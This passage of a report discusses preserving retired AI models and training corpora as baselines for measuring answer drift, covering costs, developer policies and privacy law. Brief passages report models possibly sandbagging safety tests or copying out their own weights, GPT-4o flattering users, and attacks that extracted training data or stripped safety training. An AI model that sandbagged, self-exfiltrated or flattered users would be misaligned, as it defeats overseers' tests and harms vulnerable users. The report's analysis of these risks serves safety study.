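and the chance of at least one switch in an answer of $L$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^L$. For a one-word answer that is 0.3%, but for 500 tokens it is about 80%. A drift test that asks for a plain yes or no should therefore lose little from a change of GPU, though contested questions may be closer to a tie than the average token. If the model reasons at length first, its text will nearly always differ.

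A rerun can produce different text and still lead to the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues ran models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In the worst case, a reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, but the test was a maths competition with only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

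Answers can also change on a single machine. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes deliberate randomness in choosing tokens, which an operator can control with a fixed "seed", from numerical effects, which a seed doesn't control. One such effect comes from batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Willison quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that a busy server uses larger batches, which changes the order of the sums, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. An archive can fix the batch size, but the answers saved while the model was in service will still contain this variation.

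Researchers have found ways to remove most of the numerical differences, but these make the model slower or use more memory. Yuan and colleagues kept the weights in 16 bits but did the arithmetic in 32, which reduced the share of differing problems to 3.4% or less. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of the sums in the layers that do most of the computation. Two of their three models then gave identical text on all three GPUs, and the third differed on a single problem. Badash and colleagues used a method closer to emulation, reproducing the matrix arithmetic of three generations of Nvidia chips bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Their method is slow and covers only part of what a model does. It also works only if the auditor knows which GPU did the original calculation, so it is worth recording the GPU before the data centre replaces its machines.

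### How close is close enough?

More exact arithmetic makes a restored model consistent from one run to the next, but it doesn't recreate the rounding errors of the original service. For most drift tests, it's enough that the restored model's answers differ from the saved answers no more than the saved answers differed from each other.

In the earlier worked example, an old model changed 93 of its 1,000 answers when the analyst ran it twice. Suppose the custodian had saved one of those runs, and the restored model disagrees with it on 100 of the same 1,000 questions. That is no cause for concern, because chance alone can easily produce a difference of about 25 between the two counts. Up to about 120 disagreements would be compatible with a faithful restoration. If the restored model disagreed on 150 questions, the custodian should look for a fault, starting with the template, the system prompt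 and the default settings.

The custodian should also check whether restoration shifts answers in one direction, since a slight increase in the share of yes answers would look like drift. If the goal is to detect a drift of 5 points, restoration should account for a shift of less than about 2 points. Confirming this takes about 1,440 reference questions if 9.3% of answers change, according to the formula given earlier for showing that two models agree.

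Yuan and colleagues recommend running a model several times with some randomness and reporting the average with error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic if only one run is possible. An archive can follow the first suggestion by saving, for example, ten answers to each question before the model is retired. It should also save the token probabilities, which *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) uses to measure numerical variation. They can reveal a small shift even when the chosen words are the same.

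### The cost of storing a model and the cost of running it

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, occupies 2 TB, or 6 TB in three copies. Large cloud companies' list prices range from roughly 0.1 cents per gigabyte a month for archival storage, where retrieval can take hours, to about 2.3 cents for storage that is available immediately. Three copies would cost between about $72 and $1,700 a year, a negligible expense for a large AI company even if prices doubled.

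To run, the model must be loaded into the memory of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. The weights alone would fill 25 accelerators with 80 GB each, leaving no room for the text the model is processing. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is four servers, or 32 accelerators. At the earlier rate of $2 an hour per A100, renting 32 costs $64 an hour, or about $561,000 a year if the model is always available. Newer accelerators with 288 GB each could fit the model on a single server, though each one costs more to rent.

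Using one byte for each weight would halve the memory needed, but compressed models give different answers to some questions. A baseline should therefore run at its original precision.

The training text may take up more space than the model. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, would take up 60 TB at four bytes per token, thirty times the size of the weights. Three copies would cost about $50,000 a year at the higher storage price, but only $2,200 at the archival price, which is suitable for text that people seldom consult. If several models were trained on the same text, the archive needs only one set of copies for all of them.

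Staff cost more than storage. The table assumes that two engineers, at $200,000 each including overheads, look after the collection. They restore every model twice a year for an eight-hour test, and researchers use each one for another 80 hours. The table also assumes that every model has its own corpus in archival storage.

| Yearly cost | 1 model | 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, three copies | $1,700 | $33,000 |
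| Training text, three copies | $2,200 | $43,000 |
| Restoration tests | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Research use | $5,100 | $102,000 |
| Staff | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| **Total, running models on request** | **$410,000** | **$599,000** |
| Accelerators alone, if every model is always available | $561,000 | $11.2 million |

The staff figure is the least certain. Engineers have to update old code when they replace hardware or find a security flaw, and the work depends more on how many different architectures they maintain than on how many models. Twenty unrelated models could easily need a bigger team than twenty versions of one model family, which might need little more attention than two versions would. A company that already has such engineers would also pay less than a library starting from nothing.

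### Does every extra model cost as much as the last?

We can use these figures to test Anthropic's argument that it must retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public rise roughly in proportion to their number. The argument holds for models that are always available, because each needs its own accelerators even when nobody is using it. Keeping twenty models available therefore costs twenty times as much as keeping one.

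The argument doesn't hold for a company's whole computing bill. If customers divide their requests among more models, the company still answers the same number of requests, but less efficiently. To produce each token, the accelerators have to read through the model's weights, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. With a nearly forgotten model, they may do that work for a single person instead of spreading it over many users. An old model can therefore cost a great deal per answer and still add little to a large company's total spending.

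In the table, each additional model adds about $10,000 a year if it is restored only on request, compared with $561,000 if it is always available. The main drawback of restoring models on request is delay. Moving 2 TB over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes, and retrieving it from archival storage first could take hours. That delay hardly matters to someone comparing a 2026 model with one from 2040.

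Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason to end ordinary public service but a weak one to end all access. The cost of the complexity it mentions is harder to estimate, because restoring a model that nobody has run for five years may take weeks of repairs. Regular restoration tests reduce that risk, and in this example they cost less than storing the weights.

### Which models should an archive keep?

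Archivists call this decision appraisal. Traditional archives destroy most records they are offered because shelf space and staff are limited. Weights are cheap enough to store that a developer could reasonably keep all of them. But reference outputs, documentation and testing take people's time, so an archive still has to choose which models should get all three. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), which describes plans for preserving AI in European cultural institutions, lists how much data to keep, and where, as an open question.

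The simplest rule is to keep the most widely used models. This suits research on public exposure and also preserves the models used in much of the scientific literature. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) notes that research use is concentrated on a few models from even fewer producers. But companies rarely publish how many people use each version, and a model built into other firms' products may have had far more users than its name recognition suggests.

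Selecting by influence would favour models that other developers built on. *Inherited Weights* reports that a modified model takes its tokenizer, most of its knowledge and many of its cultural defaults from its parent. One well-preserved ancestor can therefore help explain hundreds of descendants. It can't replace them as a baseline, because further training may change the answers an analyst wants to compare.

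Milička and colleagues chose models considered breakthroughs or state of the art at the time. They made exceptions for two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, because both had attracted so much public interest. Choosing models by technical novelty preserves landmark models such as GPT-3, but it tends to skip the modest updates in between, which a drift test needs to show when a change happened. For example, GPT-4.1 discouraged self-harm less often than the older GPT-4o, but it was hardly a breakthrough, so an archive limited to breakthroughs would have missed the change.

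All three rules favour large models from rich companies, most of which work best in English. An archive that kept only those models would give a misleading picture of what people in 2026 could learn from AI. The small Qwen model in the tests described earlier discouraged violence far less often than GPT-5.4, and people with cheap hardware often run small models. A historian who had only the famous models might conclude that the period's chatbots were much safer than many of them were.

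An English-only collection would also make it hard to tell how far a drift had spread. Suppose that between 2026 and 2030 the leading American chatbots stop describing the atomic bombings as a matter of dispute. If models developed in Japan, mainly from Japanese text, kept their old answer, the cause would probably lie in American companies' training or in English sources. If they changed too, the analyst would look for a wider cause, such as new scholarship or developers training on one another's output. Asking ChatGPT the same questions in Japanese would help, but it would still test only one company's product.

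If archivists saved only famous models, they would miss the Kenyan speech models, which transcribe Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. These models don't answer questions, but their mistakes could enter the text that later models learn from. The project keeps checksums and detailed records for each model it has adopted, but these are scattered across private storage, experiment files and logs, with no complete public copy. If the team broke up, an outsider might find it very hard to reassemble them.

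Such models are small enough to keep. A model with a billion weights takes up 2 GB, so a thousand of them would need only as much space as the hypothetical trillion-weight model. The cost is in finding and documenting them. An archive could store the weights of every model it can lawfully obtain, give full treatment to the most used and most influential, and reserve part of its budget for languages and regions that those choices leave out. It could also give full treatment to a small random sample of the rest, as archivists already do with routine case files. Later researchers could then estimate what ordinary models were like without relying on anyone's judgement in 2026 about which ones would matter.

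## Who keeps retired models and corpora now, and what does the law require?

A large developer could afford to store every model it has made, but Anthropic appears to be the only one that has publicly promised to. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish when they will stop serving each model, but not what will happen to its weights. European and American law mostly requires developers to keep documents about their models, rather than the models themselves or their training text. The main exception is when the models or text are evidence for a lawsuit.

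### Anthropic's promise

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Including internal models is helpful because they may have rated answers or written training text for the released ones.

Anthropic also writes a report on each model it retires and interviews the model about its development and use. Staff record any preferences the model expresses about future models but don't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its own retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial version of a support page.

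A model's answers in such an interview can depend on who is asking. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several people who think Claude models are more guarded with Anthropic's staff, including one who suggests using outside interviewers. Mowshowitz doubts that the version of a model outsiders meet is any more "real". The interviews would be more useful for studying drift if Anthropic also asked each model a set of factual questions and saved the answers, since the model would still be running in its original set-up. The announcement doesn't include a plan to do this.

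Anthropic's promise doesn't mention training data either, or the tokenizer, filters and other files needed to run a model as people used it. It also doesn't give outsiders access to stored models. Anthropic says only that it could make them available again and is exploring whether to keep some of them public. Nobody outside the company can check that the weights are intact. Mowshowitz also objects that the promise ends if Anthropic ceases to exist, and suggests that the company could commit to handing the weights to someone else if that happens.

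### What happened to Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remains available to everyone who pays for the Claude app, and to developers and researchers who apply for API access. The company says it intends to grant those requests liberally.

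In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model was given a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff can veto an essay but don't edit the ones they post. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* was sceptical of the interview and the newsletter. The essays are a poor baseline for drift because Anthropic planned to vary the prompts and perhaps show the model recent news.

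The continued access is much more useful, because a researcher can put a new question to a model released in March 2024 and compare its answer with a current model's. The API is better for this than the app, which adds its own system prompt.

But Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. Claude 3 Haiku, which belongs to the same family as Opus 3 and came out in the same month, went out of service on 20 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude Sonnet 4 in June. If Anthropic keeps its promise to preserve weights, it still has those of all three, but outsiders can test only one of its retired models, Opus 3. They can't tell from that model alone whether an answer was typical of Anthropic's models in 2024.

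### Keeping models for their own sake

Anthropic keeps weights partly because models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative of its reasons. Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, is entirely in favour of archiving weights but dismisses concern for the models' welfare as "bizarre science fiction".

*Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's promise, takes the concern seriously but questions whether storage alone would help. If an AI system has interests, it isn't clear whether they belong to the model in general, to a copy running on particular hardware, or to a single conversation. Saving the weights might not keep a copy or conversation alive, just as saving someone's DNA would not keep that person alive. The essay still calls the promise a good precedent.

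Auditors and people who want to protect a model may need different kinds of access. An auditor needs an unchanging copy and permission to ask it thousands of questions, including unpleasant ones, and may also want to retrain copies to calibrate the test, as Kaplan did with harmful medical advice. A person concerned for the model might instead want to save its conversations, let it pursue its interests and limit who can alter it. Janus, a pseudonymous writer quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that Opus 3 worries about people creating corrupted versions of it. Continued learning after retirement might be good for a model, but the model would no longer be a fixed baseline.

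### What other developers promise

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, according to the November 2026 version of its deprecations page. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The company can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. It defines a model as shut down when the model "no longer accepts requests through the standard API", a definition that doesn't cover whether the weights still exist.

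The same page says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. This implies that OpenAI keeps the weights of at least some models for a while after withdrawing them, but it doesn't say which models or for how long. Sam Altman's remark about saving GPT-4's weights for historians is the closest thing to a promise, and it covers only that model.

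Google's wording sounds more final. Google Cloud describes retired models as "permanently deactivated" on Vertex AI, its service for businesses, and says that requests for them usually return an error. It released the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 May 2024 and retired it exactly a year later. But "permanently deactivated" describes the service, and Google appears to have made no public promise to keep or delete the weights.

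Microsoft likewise defines a retired model as one that customers can no longer use, and appears to have made no promise about weights. It also sets its own retirement dates for the OpenAI models it sells. Microsoft scheduled the first version of GPT-4o to retire on 1 October 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI's date. For GPT-3, OpenAI's date came first. A researcher trying to finish an experiment should check both companies' schedules.

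Meta also seems to have made no general promise to keep its weights. Its licence for Llama 3.1 lets users copy and share the model, but anyone who breaks the terms can lose the right to use it and must then delete it. xAI has released the weights of some older models, including Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025, which helps outside researchers more than a promise of private storage would. However, neither release included the training corpus.

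### The October 2026 shutdowns

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw a large group of models on 23 October. The models listed in OpenAI's *Deprecations* include the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first version of GPT-4o and several reasoning models, such as o1 and o4-mini. Batista reported that the shutdown went ahead. OpenAI was also due to withdraw davinci-002, its replacement for GPT-3, on 28 September, which would leave researchers with neither model.

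(The page is not a perfect record. It lists one preview version of GPT-4 under both 26 March and 23 October.)

At the same time, customers lost access to the versions of these models they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data. They never had the weights, so they couldn't keep a copy. OpenAI also planned to close its Evals platform, where developers kept tests of models, on 30 November, so anyone with old tests there needed to export them before then.

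The remaining versions of GPT-4o will leave the API on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, on 14 October, although its own minimum for generally available models is six. Its page gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains about it. In another, posted the same day as the notice, a user asks for saved output from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A month later, nobody had replied to that request.

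### The campaign for GPT-4o

GPT-4o has inspired the largest public campaign to keep an old model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes how the campaign's demands changed. At first, users wanted OpenAI to keep the model in ChatGPT, and their protests in August 2025 brought it back for six months.

In September 2025, users noticed that OpenAI was sending some emotional or sensitive messages to another model even when they had selected GPT-4o, which the company said was a safety measure. Saved chats labelled GPT-4o may therefore include another model's answers.

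OpenAI said it was removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition launched that month, replied that free users couldn't choose it and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. The petition asked OpenAI to release the model's weights under a non-commercial research licence. On 10 February, the movement's organisers, #keep4o (2026), announced a formal campaign against OpenAI.

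In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also permits commercial use. If OpenAI wasn't ready to decide, the coalition wanted it at least to promise not to delete the weights. On 7 October, a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release "archival" open weights for retired models, without their training data, training methods or internal tools. BlueBeba accused OpenAI of treating GPT-4o as too valuable to release even though it considered the model too outdated to serve.

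量子位 reported that, as of 11 October, OpenAI had not responded to the requests about weights. In an open letter in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, the developer Lify makes more modest requests: a published policy on what happens to weights, a minimum standard of documentation, and a period for researchers to comment before a major model is retired.

OpenAI's August 2024 system card rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, but borderline medium for persuasion, the risk most relevant to the lawsuits accusing the model of manipulating vulnerable users. The coalition cites only the low ratings when it argues that releasing the weights would be safe. The card is also a weak guide to a version from seven months later.

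Few people are asking for an archive. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed the petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT, but only 472 had signed the one to release its weights. Researchers have a stronger case than these numbers suggest, since thousands of the papers Dong and colleagues examined used the model. But most researchers would not need an open release if OpenAI kept every version and let them apply for access.

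It matters which version of GPT-4o OpenAI keeps. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse even dangerous decisions, then withdrew it within days. The campaigners want the March version, but the withdrawn update might be more important to save for someone studying how chatbots came to endorse false beliefs.

### Public repositories and volunteers

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts more than two million of them. Whoever uploads a model can delete it, so Tom's Guide is too optimistic in saying that such models "live on indefinitely" there. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a very popular image generator, without explanation. Programs that downloaded the model from that address stopped working until users pointed them to another copy.

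A popular model usually remains available after its developer withdraws it because many people have copies. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 about a day after releasing it, saying they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Volunteers had already downloaded the model and soon put it back online. A model with only a few downloads might have been lost permanently.

Services that run other companies' models are even less permanent. GitHub closed its model catalogue, GitHub Models, on 30 July 2026, after two brief planned interruptions to warn users (GitHub, 2026). Research that depended on the service needed a new host, whose settings might differ, though the closure didn't destroy anyone's weights.

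Training corpora are harder to keep online than models because they contain other people's work. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published an 825-gigabyte corpus called the Pile in 2020 and later trained its Pythia models on it. One part of the Pile, Books3, contained about 197,000 books. The Eye, the volunteer archive that hosted Books3, took it down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Anyone can still download the Pythia models, including copies saved during training, but EleutherAI no longer has an official host for the full corpus they were trained on.

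The Allen Institute's OLMo is a better example for an archive to follow because the institute publishes the weights, the training corpus, the code and copies of the model from many stages of training. An outsider can ask OLMo a question, search its corpus for matching passages and see roughly when in training the answer changed. Far fewer people use OLMo than ChatGPT, so it is more useful for studying how drift could arise than for recording what the public was told.

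Another solution is to publish a list of documents and leave the documents themselves in an archive. The Stack v2, a 2024 corpus of computer code, mainly supplies identifiers for files in Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public code. Each identifier is derived from a file's contents, so it can't start pointing to a different file, which is the main weakness of a list of web addresses. The corpus still depends on Software Heritage keeping the files available.

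Libraries mostly hold text. Harvard's collection, which supplied most of the corpus for the 1913 model, is the clearest example of how valuable that text can be. The national libraries of Norway and Sweden have also trained language models on their collections, but they distribute them through Hugging Face. The Computer History Museum in California published the original source code of AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition program, after about five years of negotiating with Google, which owned the code. A museum hoping to acquire GPT-4 could expect at least as much difficulty.

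Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database Redis, argues on the blog antirez that saving public weights should be a priority. Web pages are disappearing, and Sanfilippo expects attempts to save everything to fail because they cost a lot and earn nothing. A large open-weight model such as DeepSeek V3 already contains a compressed, imperfect copy of much of the web. Preserving such models would be far easier, and Sanfilippo thinks this is better than nothing. Sanfilippo also wants people to support the Internet Archive and developers to train models on its collection.

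This is a good reason to store the weights, but they are a poor substitute for the original pages. If a future historian asked DeepSeek V3 about a lost blog, the model might generate a post that never existed, and the historian would have no copy of the blog to check it against.

### Laws on keeping records

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT-5, and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on keeping AI models, so the main rules come from states and the courts.

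| Rule | What someone must keep | For how long | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documents | 10 years after release, if the developer is outside the EU | Since August 2025; from August 2027 for older models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical and quality-control documents | 10 years after release | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least 6 months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
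| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Full versions of safety documents published with redactions | 5 years | Since January 2026 |
| California's employment rules | Data that employers' automated systems use or produce | 4 years | Since October 2025 |
| American rules on evidence | Anything relevant, including weights and corpora | Until the dispute ends | Once someone can reasonably expect a lawsuit |

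For a general-purpose model, the EU documents must describe the architecture, the training process, and where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years. The Act sets no period for European developers, but those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to keep past versions for ten years too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, while Meta refused. (Developers of open-source models are exempt from this paperwork unless their models are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".)

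These documents would help a custodian restore a model or explain a change in its answers. But researchers can't use them to find out how a model would answer a new question, and they may not exist for the models people most want to study. Developers have until August 2027 to document models released before August 2025. OpenAI will have withdrawn GPT-4o from its API by then, so it may never have to document that model under the Act.

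The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including the web domains that supplied the most text. California has required a more general summary since January 2026. Neither law requires developers to keep the data. A summary might show that a model was trained on text from the EPA's website, for example, but not whether that text included the climate change page from before or after the agency edited it.

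The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts. These duties include keeping logs for at least six months. The logs record events that help people monitor the system and identify risks, but they need not include every answer in full. Six months is also too short to compare one generation of models with the next, though operators may keep logs for longer if privacy law allows.

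California's employment rules come closer to covering corpora. The data an employer must keep can include data used to develop or customise a system for that employer. This could preserve a small fine-tuning dataset, but not the text the underlying model was trained on.

New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for five years after withdrawing the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. Outsiders can't repeat a test without the model, though, and even the original version didn't require developers to keep it.

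### Evidence after incidents and in lawsuits

The EU rule closest to a duty to preserve a model applies after a serious incident. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. That could protect the weights, the system prompt and the filters, at least briefly. But a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so the rule would probably not have applied to the changes to Grok's instructions in 2025. Developers that sign the safety part of the code of practice agree to keep records of serious incidents involving their most powerful models for at least five years. That commitment covers documents about the incident, and California's law requires a report, but neither requires a copy of the model.

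Lawsuits can require much more. In American federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence. If it loses irreplaceable electronic evidence, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. If it destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable, or even decide the case against that party. State courts have similar rules.

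Both weights and corpora can be evidence in lawsuits. Authors suing OpenAI obtained the recovered book datasets as evidence. Several families are suing the company over GPT-4o's conversations with their relatives, and that version's behavior is central to their claims. OpenAI therefore probably has to keep the relevant weights for now, whatever it decides about the campaigners' request. That duty would end with the lawsuits, and it doesn't give anyone outside them access to the weights.

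A judge can also order a company to keep material it would normally delete. In May 2025, in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve such ChatGPT output, including deleted chats from most consumer accounts. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new material ended on 26 September. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 during those months, so the logs could show what ChatGPT told a great many people before and after the change. The logs also contain private conversations, and OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could see them.

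The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give companies another reason to keep old models. It covers software, including AI, released after 9 December 2026, and people can generally bring claims for up to ten years. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it still has, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep weights, and a company that had deleted a model would have nothing to disclose. But a court can also presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one, and the company would find it much harder to rebut that presumption without the model.

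## What harm could stored models and corpora do, and when must they be deleted?

Anyone who keeps an old model as a baseline also keeps whatever is dangerous or private in it. The risk depends mostly on who has access to the model. A custodian could seal a copy in storage, let approved researchers query it, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Risk | Sealed copy | Researchers can query it | Anyone can download it |
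|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Possible, mainly by insiders | More likely, since the weights are on a running server | Nothing left to steal |
| Misuse | Only after a theft | Possible, but the custodian can log and refuse requests | Nobody can monitor or stop it |
| Weak safeguards | Irrelevant until someone runs the model | The custodian can add newer filters | Users can remove any safeguards |
| Trade secrets | Safe unless the copy leaks | Partly exposed through the answers | Weights and architecture become public |

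A sealed copy is the safest because a file of weights does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer, but it can still be stolen. In 2024 the research institute RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights. Many of them would fail against an encrypted drive with no network connection, but a dishonest employee with the key could still copy the weights. Keeping three copies to protect against loss also increases the risk of theft.

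Someone who can only query a stored model may still be able to recover some of its weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the public API to recover the whole final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. They also learned a dimension of each model that OpenAI had kept secret. A custodian can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries and withholding token probabilities, though a drift test may need many queries and access to those probabilities.

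Publishing a model can't be undone, as Microsoft found when it withdrew WizardLM-2 after a day and volunteers put it back online. Publishing a model also lets anyone retrain it. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Old models often have weaker safeguards. In the tests described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm far less often than GPT-5.4. The harm an old model adds depends on what people can already get elsewhere. The GPT-4 of 2023 would add little harm as a source of technical help, since anyone can download models that are at least as capable. But a model behind the frontier can still flatter a vulnerable person or encourage a delusion, so GPT-4o could still do the kind of harm described in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

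### Should a developer destroy a dangerous model?

When Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models, it announced no exception for a model that turned out to be dangerous. In *On model weight preservation* (2025), the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström argues that the company shouldn't have made the promise, though he accepts much of the case for keeping old models, including their value for research.

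Häggström thinks Anthropic should never have promised to keep its models' weights, because it is plausible enough that a model will turn out to be too dangerous to keep. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, partly because a capable model might deliberately do badly on them, and people have gone on finding new abilities in models for months after release. Anthropic could therefore discover that a model already in use is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The company must be able to shut such a model down quickly. If it keeps the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or one of its "cousins" might copy them out. If the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights would be reckless, and Anthropic ought to break its promise and delete them.

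There is good evidence that people discover some of a model's abilities late. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised the score of one version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to its weights. A sealed model could therefore become more dangerous as people learn better ways of using it, so a custodian can't rely forever on a safety test from the year of release.

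Whether the weights could get out depends on how the company stores them. A model that nobody is running can't copy itself, and another AI system could copy it only with access to the drive. Offline storage therefore removes most of the risk that a model escapes, but less of the risk that someone steals it.

Destroying the weights has limits too. The developer has to find every copy, including those held by cloud companies that offer the model. The developer would still have the corpus, the code and the staff who built the model, and a rival might soon build something similar. Destruction mainly delays the danger, but that delay could matter a great deal if people needed a year to repair the software that the model could break into.

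A reader who replied to Häggström proposed moving a dangerous model to a secure site with no network connection, where researchers could study it until a fixed date, when it would be destroyed. Smallpox is a precedent. After the disease was eradicated, two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, held the official stocks of the virus. World Health Organization members planned to have the stocks destroyed by the end of 1993, but they postponed the date several times, and the laboratories kept the virus. In 2014, workers also found forgotten vials in a storage room near Washington. An expiry date is only useful if somebody enforces it and the custodian knows where all the copies are.

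Häggström has accepted that isolated storage might sometimes be sensible, but worries that an earlier promise would distort the decision. Anthropic could deal with this by writing the exception in advance. It could name the abilities that would trigger a review, choose people outside the product team to decide, and set a deadline. It could also save the model's answers to a test battery soon after release, so that destroying the weights wouldn't destroy the whole baseline. (If the weights were evidence in a lawsuit, the company would need the court's permission first.)

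Häggström's argument shows that a promise to preserve retired models should have exceptions. But it is a poor reason to destroy most of them, because they are weaker than their replacements and than many models anyone can download.

### Personal data in corpora and weights

A training corpus can hold personal data, such as telephone numbers posted on forums, and a model can memorise it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on ChatGPT queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text, some containing personal details. They mainly did this by telling the model to repeat one word forever. OpenAI has since retired that year's versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but an exact copy would presumably have the same weakness.

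The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered whether this right can apply to a model's weights. It concluded that training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even when nobody designed the model to reproduce it. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, by extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant. Regulators decide this case by case.

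The opinion allows them to treat an internal model differently from a public one, because fewer people can attack the internal one. Sealing a model could therefore help a custodian show that the model is anonymous, while publishing the same weights could make that much harder.

*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, explains how developers should handle requests about personal data. They can retrain the model without the data, which is the most effective remedy, or filter its output if retraining would be disproportionate. In one example, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In another, a model built for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.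 CNIL warns that as the technology improves, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

CNIL also advises developers who retrain a model to encourage recipients of earlier versions to delete or replace them. This is sensible for privacy, but it would remove the copies that drift researchers need.

### Exceptions for archives and research

The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data it needs for archiving in the public interest, or for scientific or historical research, if erasure would make that purpose impossible or seriously impair it. The archiving exception mainly suits bodies with a legal duty to preserve records, such as national archives, so an AI company that keeps its own old models would find it hard to use.

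The research exception is also narrower than it sounds. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) accept that researchers may need to keep data after a project ends so that others can reproduce the results. But researchers must show that keeping the data is strictly necessary and consider each deletion request individually. Removing one person's data will rarely do serious damage to a study that uses data from many people. Refusal is easier to justify in a small study, or in an unfinished one that follows a trend over time.

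A web corpus contains data about millions of people, so its custodian would usually struggle to refuse one person's deletion request. Deleting that person's forum posts won't change an estimate of how many pages contain the claim that the atomic bombings ended the war. Thousands of deletions might, because the people who request them won't be a random sample. A researcher studying crime news could find that the missing pages were disproportionately about people with convictions. The custodian should therefore record how much text it removed, from what kind of source and when, without repeating the personal details.

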